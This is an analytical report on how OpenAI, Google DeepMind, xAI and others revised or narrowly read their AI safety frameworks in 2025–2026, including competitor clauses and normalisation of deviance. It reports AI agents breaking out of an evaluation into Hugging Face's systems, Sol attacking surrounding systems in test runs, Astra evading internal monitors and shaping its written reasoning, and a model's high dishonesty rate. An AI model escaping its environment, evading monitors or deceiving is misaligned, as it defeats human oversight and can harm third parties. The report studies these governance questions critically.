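In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that its models were becoming more capable and that safety would increasingly depend on real safeguards. It could also now improve models without long new training runs, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace with more frequent releases. OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. This is an odd description of medium, which had been the limit for release, but removing the level changed that limit little because "medium or below" and "below high" mean the same thing.

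Its case for dropping persuasion was weaker. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk had been nearly the same, yet OpenAI had then described critical persuasion, the ability to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It reported no finding that this ability had become less dangerous. A better argument might have been that persuasion did not meet another of its new criteria, that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, since a country can often recover from propaganda.

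OpenAI also argued that many of these risks need a response from society as a whole, and that it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), replied that society may well have to respond, but that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Mowshowitz also consulted OpenAI's own model o3, which recommended at least keeping persuasion under study. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the removal in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

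In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called the new version "clearly better" than the old one. It explained more sensibly how tests and safeguards fit together, and it took the risk from internal use seriously. But Stein-Perlman wrote that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Stein-Perlman also thought the proposed safeguards were inadequate against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

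These judgements are compatible, because a framework can describe the problem more accurately and still commit the company to less. The old limits were crude, but outsiders could at least have argued about whether a model with safeguards posed medium risk. They can hardly dispute whether a risk is sufficiently small if OpenAI does not say how small it must be.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

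OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also further isolated its research computers from the internet.

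The most expensive new rule concerned monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a much smaller amount than 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, but still large for a company short of chips.

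According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in. The monitoring rule suggests that the break-in mattered a great deal. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, so its worry about Astra cannot fully explain a rule that starts at Sol's level. After 7 August it added a requirement, for Astra alone, to monitor all use of the model with tools.

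Sixteen months after critics had asked for better protection against misaligned models, OpenAI still did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. The model that escaped was in one of the unmonitored runs. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

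After the break-in, OpenAI knew of a case in which it had underestimated its models, whereas critics could only say that it might be doing so. It later concluded that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in, so the remedy was clear and OpenAI knew how to build it.

Probability also helps explain why one accident can change a company's mind when years of warnings have not. A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a safeguard is strict enough, as the first section showed. But if a catastrophe is three times as likely when a safeguard is too loose, a single catastrophe triples the odds that it is too loose. The same reasoning applies to smaller accidents such as the break-in, which was far short of a catastrophe. The break-in also brought outside scrutiny, which probably made the cost of monitoring easier to accept.

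### Releasing a Critical model

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company released it two days later.

The evidence for the rating was strong but not uniform. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests, describes how Astra attacked a widely used browser after experts gave it a goal but no advice. After 29 hours it broke out of a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found that it solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not use this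 last result to argue for a lower rating, although it could have.

OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It first offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Everyone else got a version that refused 91.5% of requests in a test with known tricks for getting round refusals, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added filters outside the model and extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all public use of Astra with tools. It built another test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. In that test, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

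OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not prove a model is reliable. Monitoring, one of the safeguards, may also be getting weaker. It depends partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute had little time and could not finish testing how Astra behaves under monitoring in longer tasks.

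Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on when Astra counted as Critical. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before announcing the rating. If the promise applied only once OpenAI had determined that a model was Critical, OpenAI never had a Critical model without safeguards it considered adequate. If serious doubt was enough, it should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written the missing standard. The same problem arose when Anthropic changed its policy so that it no longer treated a threshold as crossed in cases of doubt.

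OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. It described its requirements for Astra in blog posts and the system card. Together these may amount to a standard for Astra, but outsiders cannot learn from them what OpenAI will require of the next Critical model.

### Would the old rule have stopped Astra?

Under the 2023 wording, Astra might not have qualified for a critical rating by the first route, because nobody showed that it could break into all software. But the second route was the same in both versions, and an assessor could reasonably have concluded that Astra qualified by it. In that case, OpenAI would have needed to bring the rating down to medium before release.

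That would have been hard to show. OpenAI had promised to test protected models under the worst conditions it knew of, and about one in twelve trick requests got past Astra's own refusals. The outer filters might have caught most of those, but a strict assessor could still have refused to rate the public version medium. In the worked example, OpenAI also waited for an outside audit before it continued. But it had always allowed for limiting a model to trusted users, and it restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to them.

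So the 2025 rewording probably made the release easier to justify, but the old text would not clearly have forbidden it. Lister asks whether the people who make the later decision cite the earlier one, and the answer is clearer here than it was for Anthropic. OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a phrase it had adopted in 2025. This does not prove that the earlier decision influenced the later one, since a company will naturally use the wording of whatever rule is in force.

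If OpenAI had still had the old rule in August 2026, it could have rewritten it then, but removing a limit on dangerous models a few weeks before releasing one attracts attention. The company avoided this by replacing the limit with a judgement in 2025, when none of its models had reached even High. If this was a slippery slope, it worked through vague wording, as in Rizzo and Whitman's account. The commercial reasons to release Astra would have existed under either text, and they were probably the stronger cause.

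### The missing rewrite and the disputed team

OpenAI does not appear to have published its new framework by 5 December 2026. In August it said only that the framework would bring together its safeguards across training and release, and better reflect future models. As recently as May, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

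The closest thing to a replacement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November that covers research, internal use and public release. In it, OpenAI promises to train models in an environment with no internet connection and to stop the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. These promises are more precise than most in the 2025 framework. But until OpenAI writes them into the framework, it can relax them without revising the document whose versions outsiders compare.

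The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, separate senior staff now lead the work on each risk, so the dispute is partly over whether people organised this way are still a team.

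In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated preparedness team whose duties included monthly reports and a search for risks that nobody had yet thought of. The 2025 version described the committee and the leaders who make decisions but did not mention a preparedness team. If the *Financial Times* is right, OpenAI broke up the team without violating its published policy, because it had removed the promise fifteen months earlier. The work on each known risk may be just as good under separate leaders, but the search for unknown risks is more likely to suffer because none of them is responsible for it.

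### Two rounds of changes and the five tests

OpenAI's best reason for changing its framework in April 2025 was that a test score cannot capture every kind of safeguard. OpenAI could have learned this from experience, and it would have justified the change at any time. OpenAI named no comparable discovery about persuasion. OpenAI said it moved nuclear weapons to further study because much of the necessary information is secret, but it could have known that in 2023.

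OpenAI removed the limits just before they would have begun to constrain anything. It wrote in April that its models would soon be able to cause severe harm, and by June they were approaching the High threshold in biology. In OpenAI's favour, the same revision also tightened some rules, including those on hacking and internal use.

The new safeguard reports and rules on internal use were real substitutes for the old ratings. When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category, it mostly pointed to policies it already had. It published a list of twelve changes with the new text, including the removal of persuasion and the end of regular safety drills. The list did not mention that independent audits had become optional or that OpenAI no longer promised new tests at each doubling of effective compute. As with Anthropic's revisions, outsiders had no chance to object before the company adopted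 the changes.

On this evidence, OpenAI was justified in changing how it judges safeguards, although it should have said how much risk it would accept. Dropping persuasion from its tracked risks and weakening its promise of audits look more like erosion.

The tightening of 2026 is easier to justify. OpenAI had a specific new fact about its own mistake, and it responded with expensive rules that apply to models it had already rated below Critical. It announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it. The decision on what a Critical model needs is harder to justify, because OpenAI made it in under four weeks, while the model was awaiting release, and published the main conditions two days before the release. It could have written most of that standard in 2025, when no launch depended on it.

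## Clauses that let a company match a laxer competitor

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it added a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Anthropic had widened a similar exception six months earlier, and several other companies compare their models with rivals' in less obvious ways. Such provisions could allow one careless company to cause many others to weaken their safeguards without anyone revising a framework. They rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is useful for many purposes but depends heavily on what a model is compared with.

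### Risk compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), says it is usually easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can say with much confidence how likely a model is to cause one, but a company can test whether people get further with the model than without it.

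The baseline for measuring how much risk a new model adds might be what people can do without AI, the technology of some past year, the company's previous model or a rival's model. Suppose volunteers complete 10% of the steps in making a pathogen with a search engine, 38% with the best rival model on the market and 40% with the company's new one. The company could truthfully report that its model adds 30 percentage points compared with the search engine, or 2 compared with the rival's model.

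Developers use baselines of all these kinds, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. Google DeepMind uses two in the same document. Its misuse thresholds measure what a model adds to a world without generative AI. But once a model has crossed one, DeepMind also considers rivals' models when deciding which safeguards are enough.

The comparison with existing models makes the most sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If such a model offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, blocking it protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and much lighter testing for those well behind. But the best closed models keep improving, so an open model of a given ability might need the most intensive tests this year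 and the lightest in three years, even though it could help a terrorist just as much then.

Other industries use marginal risk too. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. The closest precedent they found is research on viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories operate under strict outside oversight.

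### What the companies wrote

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, including Anthropic, referred openly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The table shows what the other five wrote.

| Company | Date | Wording | What a rival's model can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | Adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Potentially the whole framework |
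| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | If similar models "have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk | Safeguards against misuse, and security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether a model reaches the threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models" | The overall risk assessment |
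| Amazon | February 2025 | Looks for help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Whether a model reaches the threshold, if "tools" includes other models |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires | Safeguards for High and Critical models |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

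The same framework allows a second comparison with rivals, to which these conditions don't apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on rivals' dangerous models and public evidence about their safeguards. A lax rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision at OpenAI, and OpenAI does not have to announce that this happened.

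Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention rivals' conduct. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added the broad condition in the table. Seven months later, version 3.0 (2025) replaced that condition with a narrower comparison that is easier to apply. When DeepMind decides whether a model with dangerous abilities is safe enough to release, it can take into account that other public models are just as capable and less protected.

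DeepMind also changed when it might accept weaker security for a model's weights. In February, its example was a model no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September, it was enough that comparable public models had "weaker security applied". The justification thus shifted from other models' record of doing no harm to other companies' laxer security.

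Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still allows these comparisons. It raises the recommended security level for dangerous models, but DeepMind can accept a lower level if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. DeepMind cannot use rivals' safeguards to justify releasing models that might automate AI research or escape human control. Version 3.0 made the same exception for automated research.

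Meta built the comparison into its threshold. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and one releases first. A terrorist could now use either, so the attack no longer depends on the second model, and by Meta's definition the second model isn't critical. The rule therefore restricts only the company that releases first. Microsoft's comparison is looser, but Stelling and colleagues objected that it makes the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

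### The case for matching a rival

The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a company that blocks the same requests may only send the terrorist there. The company pays for filters and loses legitimate customers whose questions the filters wrongly block, while the public is hardly any safer. Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses along these lines. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about the "social value" of safeguards that the rest of the industry doesn't adopt.

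None of the six companies gives competitive disadvantage as a reason, though Williams and colleagues suspect it matters. They add that strict safeguards can also help a company by attracting cautious customers or limiting damage to its reputation after an accident.

A more radical objection is that marginal risk lets every developer excuse its own risk-taking. In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, one participant attacks the concept because it "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". With only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should naively be at least a tenth of the total, but a reply in the same discussion suggests why it can be smaller. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each could say it adds only about 3 percentage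 points.

If the chance were 1% for each developer, the total would be about 3% and each would account for a third of it. Each developer's share of the risk therefore looks smallest when the industry as a whole is most dangerous. The arithmetic is correct and might be a reason for one company not to stop alone, but it is a poor reason to call that company's conduct acceptable. Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a person who worked in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some jurisdictions hold all the operators liable.

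### Three judgements a company would have to get right

Even if the argument is sound in principle, a company has to show that it applies to the case at hand. Williams and colleagues divide this into three steps:

1. Establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. Establish that its safeguards are weaker.
3. Establish that lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

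Companies struggle to determine whether even their own models need stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. A company knows less about a rival's model, and much of what it does know comes from announcements that may exaggerate the model's abilities. Rivals could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but the laxer company would have to cooperate.

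Safeguards are even harder to observe. A company may keep some secret so that attackers can't study them, and others, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, may not be obvious from the model's answers. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. If a company overlooks some of its rival's safeguards, it may wrongly conclude that the rival is laxer and weaken its own.

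The third step depends on how people would misuse the models. A terrorist might not know that the rival's model is dangerous, or might find it too difficult to run. If a company removes the safeguards from a more familiar product, the terrorist gets help they could not get in practice before. Two unprotected models may also be more useful together than either alone, because each can do tasks the other can't. OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk, so it could pass this step by setting a lenient standard.

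If a company answers yes at each of the three steps, and each answer has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%. A company that would save money by lowering its safeguards is also likely to lean towards yes each time.

### Risks that grow with users or combine

The terrorist example is the most favourable one for these clauses, because a single accessible model may be enough for an attack. Many other harms depend on how many people use an unsafe model. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms the mental health of 5 in every million users, and one with strong safeguards harms 1 in a million. A rival with weak safeguards and 10 million users harms 50 people, while a company with strong safeguards and 200 million users harms 200. If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its chatbot will be as safe as one already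 on the market, but it will harm 1,000 people, and the total will rise from 250 to 1,050.

Risks from models that escape human control also add up. If two unsafe models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues think the combined danger could be greater than that, because escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour. It is therefore sensible that Google DeepMind doesn't count rivals' safeguards when it releases models with abilities that could help them escape. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, covers all three areas that OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement.

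### Twenty small steps or one large one

Even if every company made these judgements perfectly, the total risk could still grow, because each release can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the level of risk that people already accept. After the release, the new level becomes the baseline. Over twenty releases, risk is multiplied by

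1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

Because the baseline moves, risk rises by 165% by the twentieth model even though every company follows the rule. A fixed baseline would have limited the twentieth model, like the first, to 5% above the original level.

Risk can rise much faster when companies compare their models with rivals' models. If six companies each release a model every four months, together they make twenty releases in a little over a year. A company that compared each model only with its own previous one would make three releases in a year, and its risk could rise by about 16%. The increase is also hard to reverse. If one company releases a safer model, the baseline may not fall, because the riskier models may still be on the market.

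Williams and colleagues compare this danger to that of a frog in slowly heated water. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns against a shift towards baselines that include existing AI models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns of a "gradual normalization of intolerable risks". The danger resembles Rizzo and Whitman's chain of similar cases, but using the latest baseline is enough to cause it, even if companies misjudge and forget nothing.

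This would be a slippery slope in the full sense, because the first release changes the standard for the second. Shared pressure on the companies might explain why they adopted such baselines, but it could not account for this effect. However, the 5% figure is invented, and risk would grow more slowly if some companies used less than their full allowance.

The other path is sudden. One company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, and every company with a competitor clause is then allowed to lower its own. The drop could come within weeks, but people would notice it and a government could step in. During the gradual rise, no single release would look alarming enough to make a government act.

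Competition would push companies to respond to a laxer competitor even without these clauses. But a company without one would have to break its framework or rewrite it in public, while a company with one only has to decide that the clause's conditions apply. The clause makes the second step easier, as in Volokh's example of the street cameras.

Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, and the other five companies published their versions between February and April 2025. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may all have responded to the same competition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, attributes the industry's retreat more generally to competition. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives".

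### One step above the worst

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom". On a scale where 100 is the strongest possible protection, OpenAI might be at 80 when a rival releases a similar model at 20. OpenAI could then drop to 21 and still keep its promise. If the rival later dropped to 10, OpenAI could follow it to 11.

If two companies had both made the promise, neither could undercut the other, so they could not push each other to keep weakening their safeguards. But a single company that had not made the promise could lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. That level may be close to zero if the company publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads them may be able to remove the safeguards.

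To stop this, OpenAI would need a minimum that didn't depend on rivals. Its clause comes close to setting one by allowing a reduction only if it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A strict reading would rule out the drop from 80 to 21 in most cases. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk has increased, and can cite the rival's model as evidence that it was already high.

### Has anyone used a clause?

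No company is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. When OpenAI released Astra at the Critical level in September 2026, it argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient, not that a rival's were worse. Legal risk may be one deterrent. Williams and colleagues note that a company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it to match a rival can hardly argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

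The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's old exception and OpenAI's clause both required a public acknowledgement, but the other companies make their comparisons as part of ordinary risk assessments. If a rival's lax model changed a decision at Google DeepMind or Microsoft, outsiders might never learn of it. The same is true of OpenAI's second comparison.

### What the 2026 AI Safety Index found

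The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause, and that some of these companies cite conditions that depend on competitors. The institute argues that such conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom".

For the index, the institute collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey. Five answered, including all four companies in this finding. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, based on 37 indicators. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute could not verify what the companies reported about themselves.

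The finding about pauses summarises comments by individual reviewers, not a count or a vote, and is somewhat broader than those comments. In the list of key findings, the phrase "undermined safety frameworks across the board" refers to all four companies, but in the detailed results one reviewer uses it only about Anthropic.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the reviewers share its worries. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios reports a reply from only one company, Mistral, which came last and was not one of the four. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety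 controls.

Readers can check the index's finding against the frameworks, which support it more strongly for some companies than for others. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level, but it added the competitor clause and left the safeguards for that level unspecified. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting work on hold, and it removed that sentence in version 3.0. The index calls this a voided commitment, though the sentence had only described a possibility. Meta loosened its rule against releasing high-risk models, but only where there is strong evidence that its safeguards work.

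### The clauses and the five tests

Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind added the comparison with competitors in a revision, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had it in their first frameworks. OpenAI cited no new fact to justify the change. It wrote in its change log that it wanted to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although its 2023 framework had contained no comparison with competitors. Anthropic had already planned for a reckless competitor in 2023, so that possibility was not new either. DeepMind's argument that safeguards work best when everyone adopts them was as strong in May 2024, when it published its first framework, as in February 2025, when it added the comparison.

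OpenAI does better on timing, because it wrote the clause before any of its models had reached High, and so before it could benefit. But the clause is not symmetric. It lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards if a rival is laxer, but does not require OpenAI to tighten them if a rival is stricter, as a mutual commitment would. DeepMind's comparisons have the same flaw.

In exchange, OpenAI accepted duties to announce any reduction and to stay ahead of the rival. DeepMind accepted no such duties, but it gave up its broad condition in September 2025. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, describes the higher security level of April 2026 as a further improvement. The review also finds that DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

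Both companies published the new wording. OpenAI also thanked outside researchers and industry peers for their contributions, so some outsiders probably had input before the clause took effect. Adding the clauses looks more like erosion than a justified revision, although OpenAI's conditions limit the damage.

A company that invoked its clause might have a better case, because a rival's release would be a specific new fact. Outsiders would still need to check the company's reasoning. OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards remain better than the rival's, but doesn't promise to share evidence for the harder claim that lowering them leaves the overall risk almost unchanged.

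## Commitments missed or read narrowly without being rewritten

A company can do less than its safety framework seems to require without revising the text or invoking a competitor clause. It can miss a deadline, release a model that exceeds a limit the company set, or decide that a rule does not apply to a particular case. Comparing versions of the framework will not reveal any of this.

These lapses are most dangerous if each one makes the next easier to accept. The best-known study of how this can happen is about the loss of a space shuttle.

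### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints might fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

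In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch back through years of earlier flights. The designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of them and looked for a cause. Tests suggested that a ring could lose even more material and still seal the joint, so they accepted the damage as a tolerable risk and the shuttle flew again. When the damage recurred, they compared it with what they had already accepted, not with the original expectation of none.

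Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone being dishonest or reckless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe. But the burden of proof had gradually shifted. At first engineers had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that the flight was unsafe.

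The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the chance of a disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of 24 safe flights was 79%. If the chance was 1 in 25, the probability was still 38%. Five years of success therefore only about doubled the odds in favour of 1 in 100 over 1 in 25.

### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They compare these companies with NASA, with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, and with Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare.

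| Mechanism | Example from another industry | Claimed parallel in AI | Main evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Competition makes any test that could delay a release unwelcome | Mostly theory and analogy |
| False assurance from past success | Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next easier to approve | A release without an accident counts in favour of both the model and its tests | Analogy, and the break-in at Hugging Face |
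| Structural secrecy, where divided work keeps warnings from the people who decide | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety teams' concerns may not affect release decisions | Statements by researchers who resigned |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write and enforce their own frameworks | The frameworks themselves |

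Only some of this evidence is direct. Anyone can check that AI companies enforce their own frameworks, but this shows that independent oversight is lacking, not that it has eroded. Several former employees have described standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm. Their testimony concerns the process at issue, but Barkett and colleagues leave a systematic study of it to future work. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real failure, but OpenAI responded with stricter rules, while NASA had responded to damaged O-rings by accepting them. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did at NASA, but three of them appeared before any AI company had a safety framework.

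They acknowledge these limits. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them so well, and such cases can show how drift leads to disaster but not how often. They also accept that companies' revisions could reflect either drift or learning, and that "consistency is not proof". As a partial test, they suggest that learning should follow new information about safety, whereas normalisation should follow competitive events. This might help to rule out learning, but revisions that follow competitive events may only show that companies were under the same pressure. Evidence of normalisation would have to show that an earlier departure from a commitment influenced a later decision.

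### A limit that xAI exceeded within a week

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records cases in which AI companies break or change their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three such cases in which the company did not rewrite its policy, the clearest of which involves xAI.

xAI agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a framework, and missed the deadline of February 2025. What it published that month was only the draft whose thresholds Grok 4 later exceeded, and METR (2025) still listed it as a draft in March. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, it also went against a promise in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, six months late.

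In that framework, xAI said it would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that this did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. xAI did not mention the limit. The framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same model card that it ran the usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control may be greater with a model that acts on its own.

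Zach Stein-Perlman, whose project AI Lab Watch spotted the breach, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because xAI published the figure, though it left readers to compare it with the limit.

There are innocent explanations. xAI may have written the limit with its main chatbot in mind. With only six days between the documents, staff may have tested the model before the limit was final. The limit may also be a poor measure of danger, since a model that lies in 49% of cases would pass.

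xAI could have loosened the rule it had breached, but it kept the limit word for word in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published four months later. It also repeated its plan to add further thresholds, but did not add any. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

### OpenAI's second condition

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model before the company uses it internally on a large scale. The introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI is "activating the associated safeguards". But in a later section, OpenAI concedes that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document its safety committee uses to judge whether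 safeguards are sufficient. The monitoring did not work in real time, so it could not prevent harm.

OpenAI said it had recently realised that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that were High in cybersecurity and could work independently for long periods, which OpenAI calls long-range autonomy.

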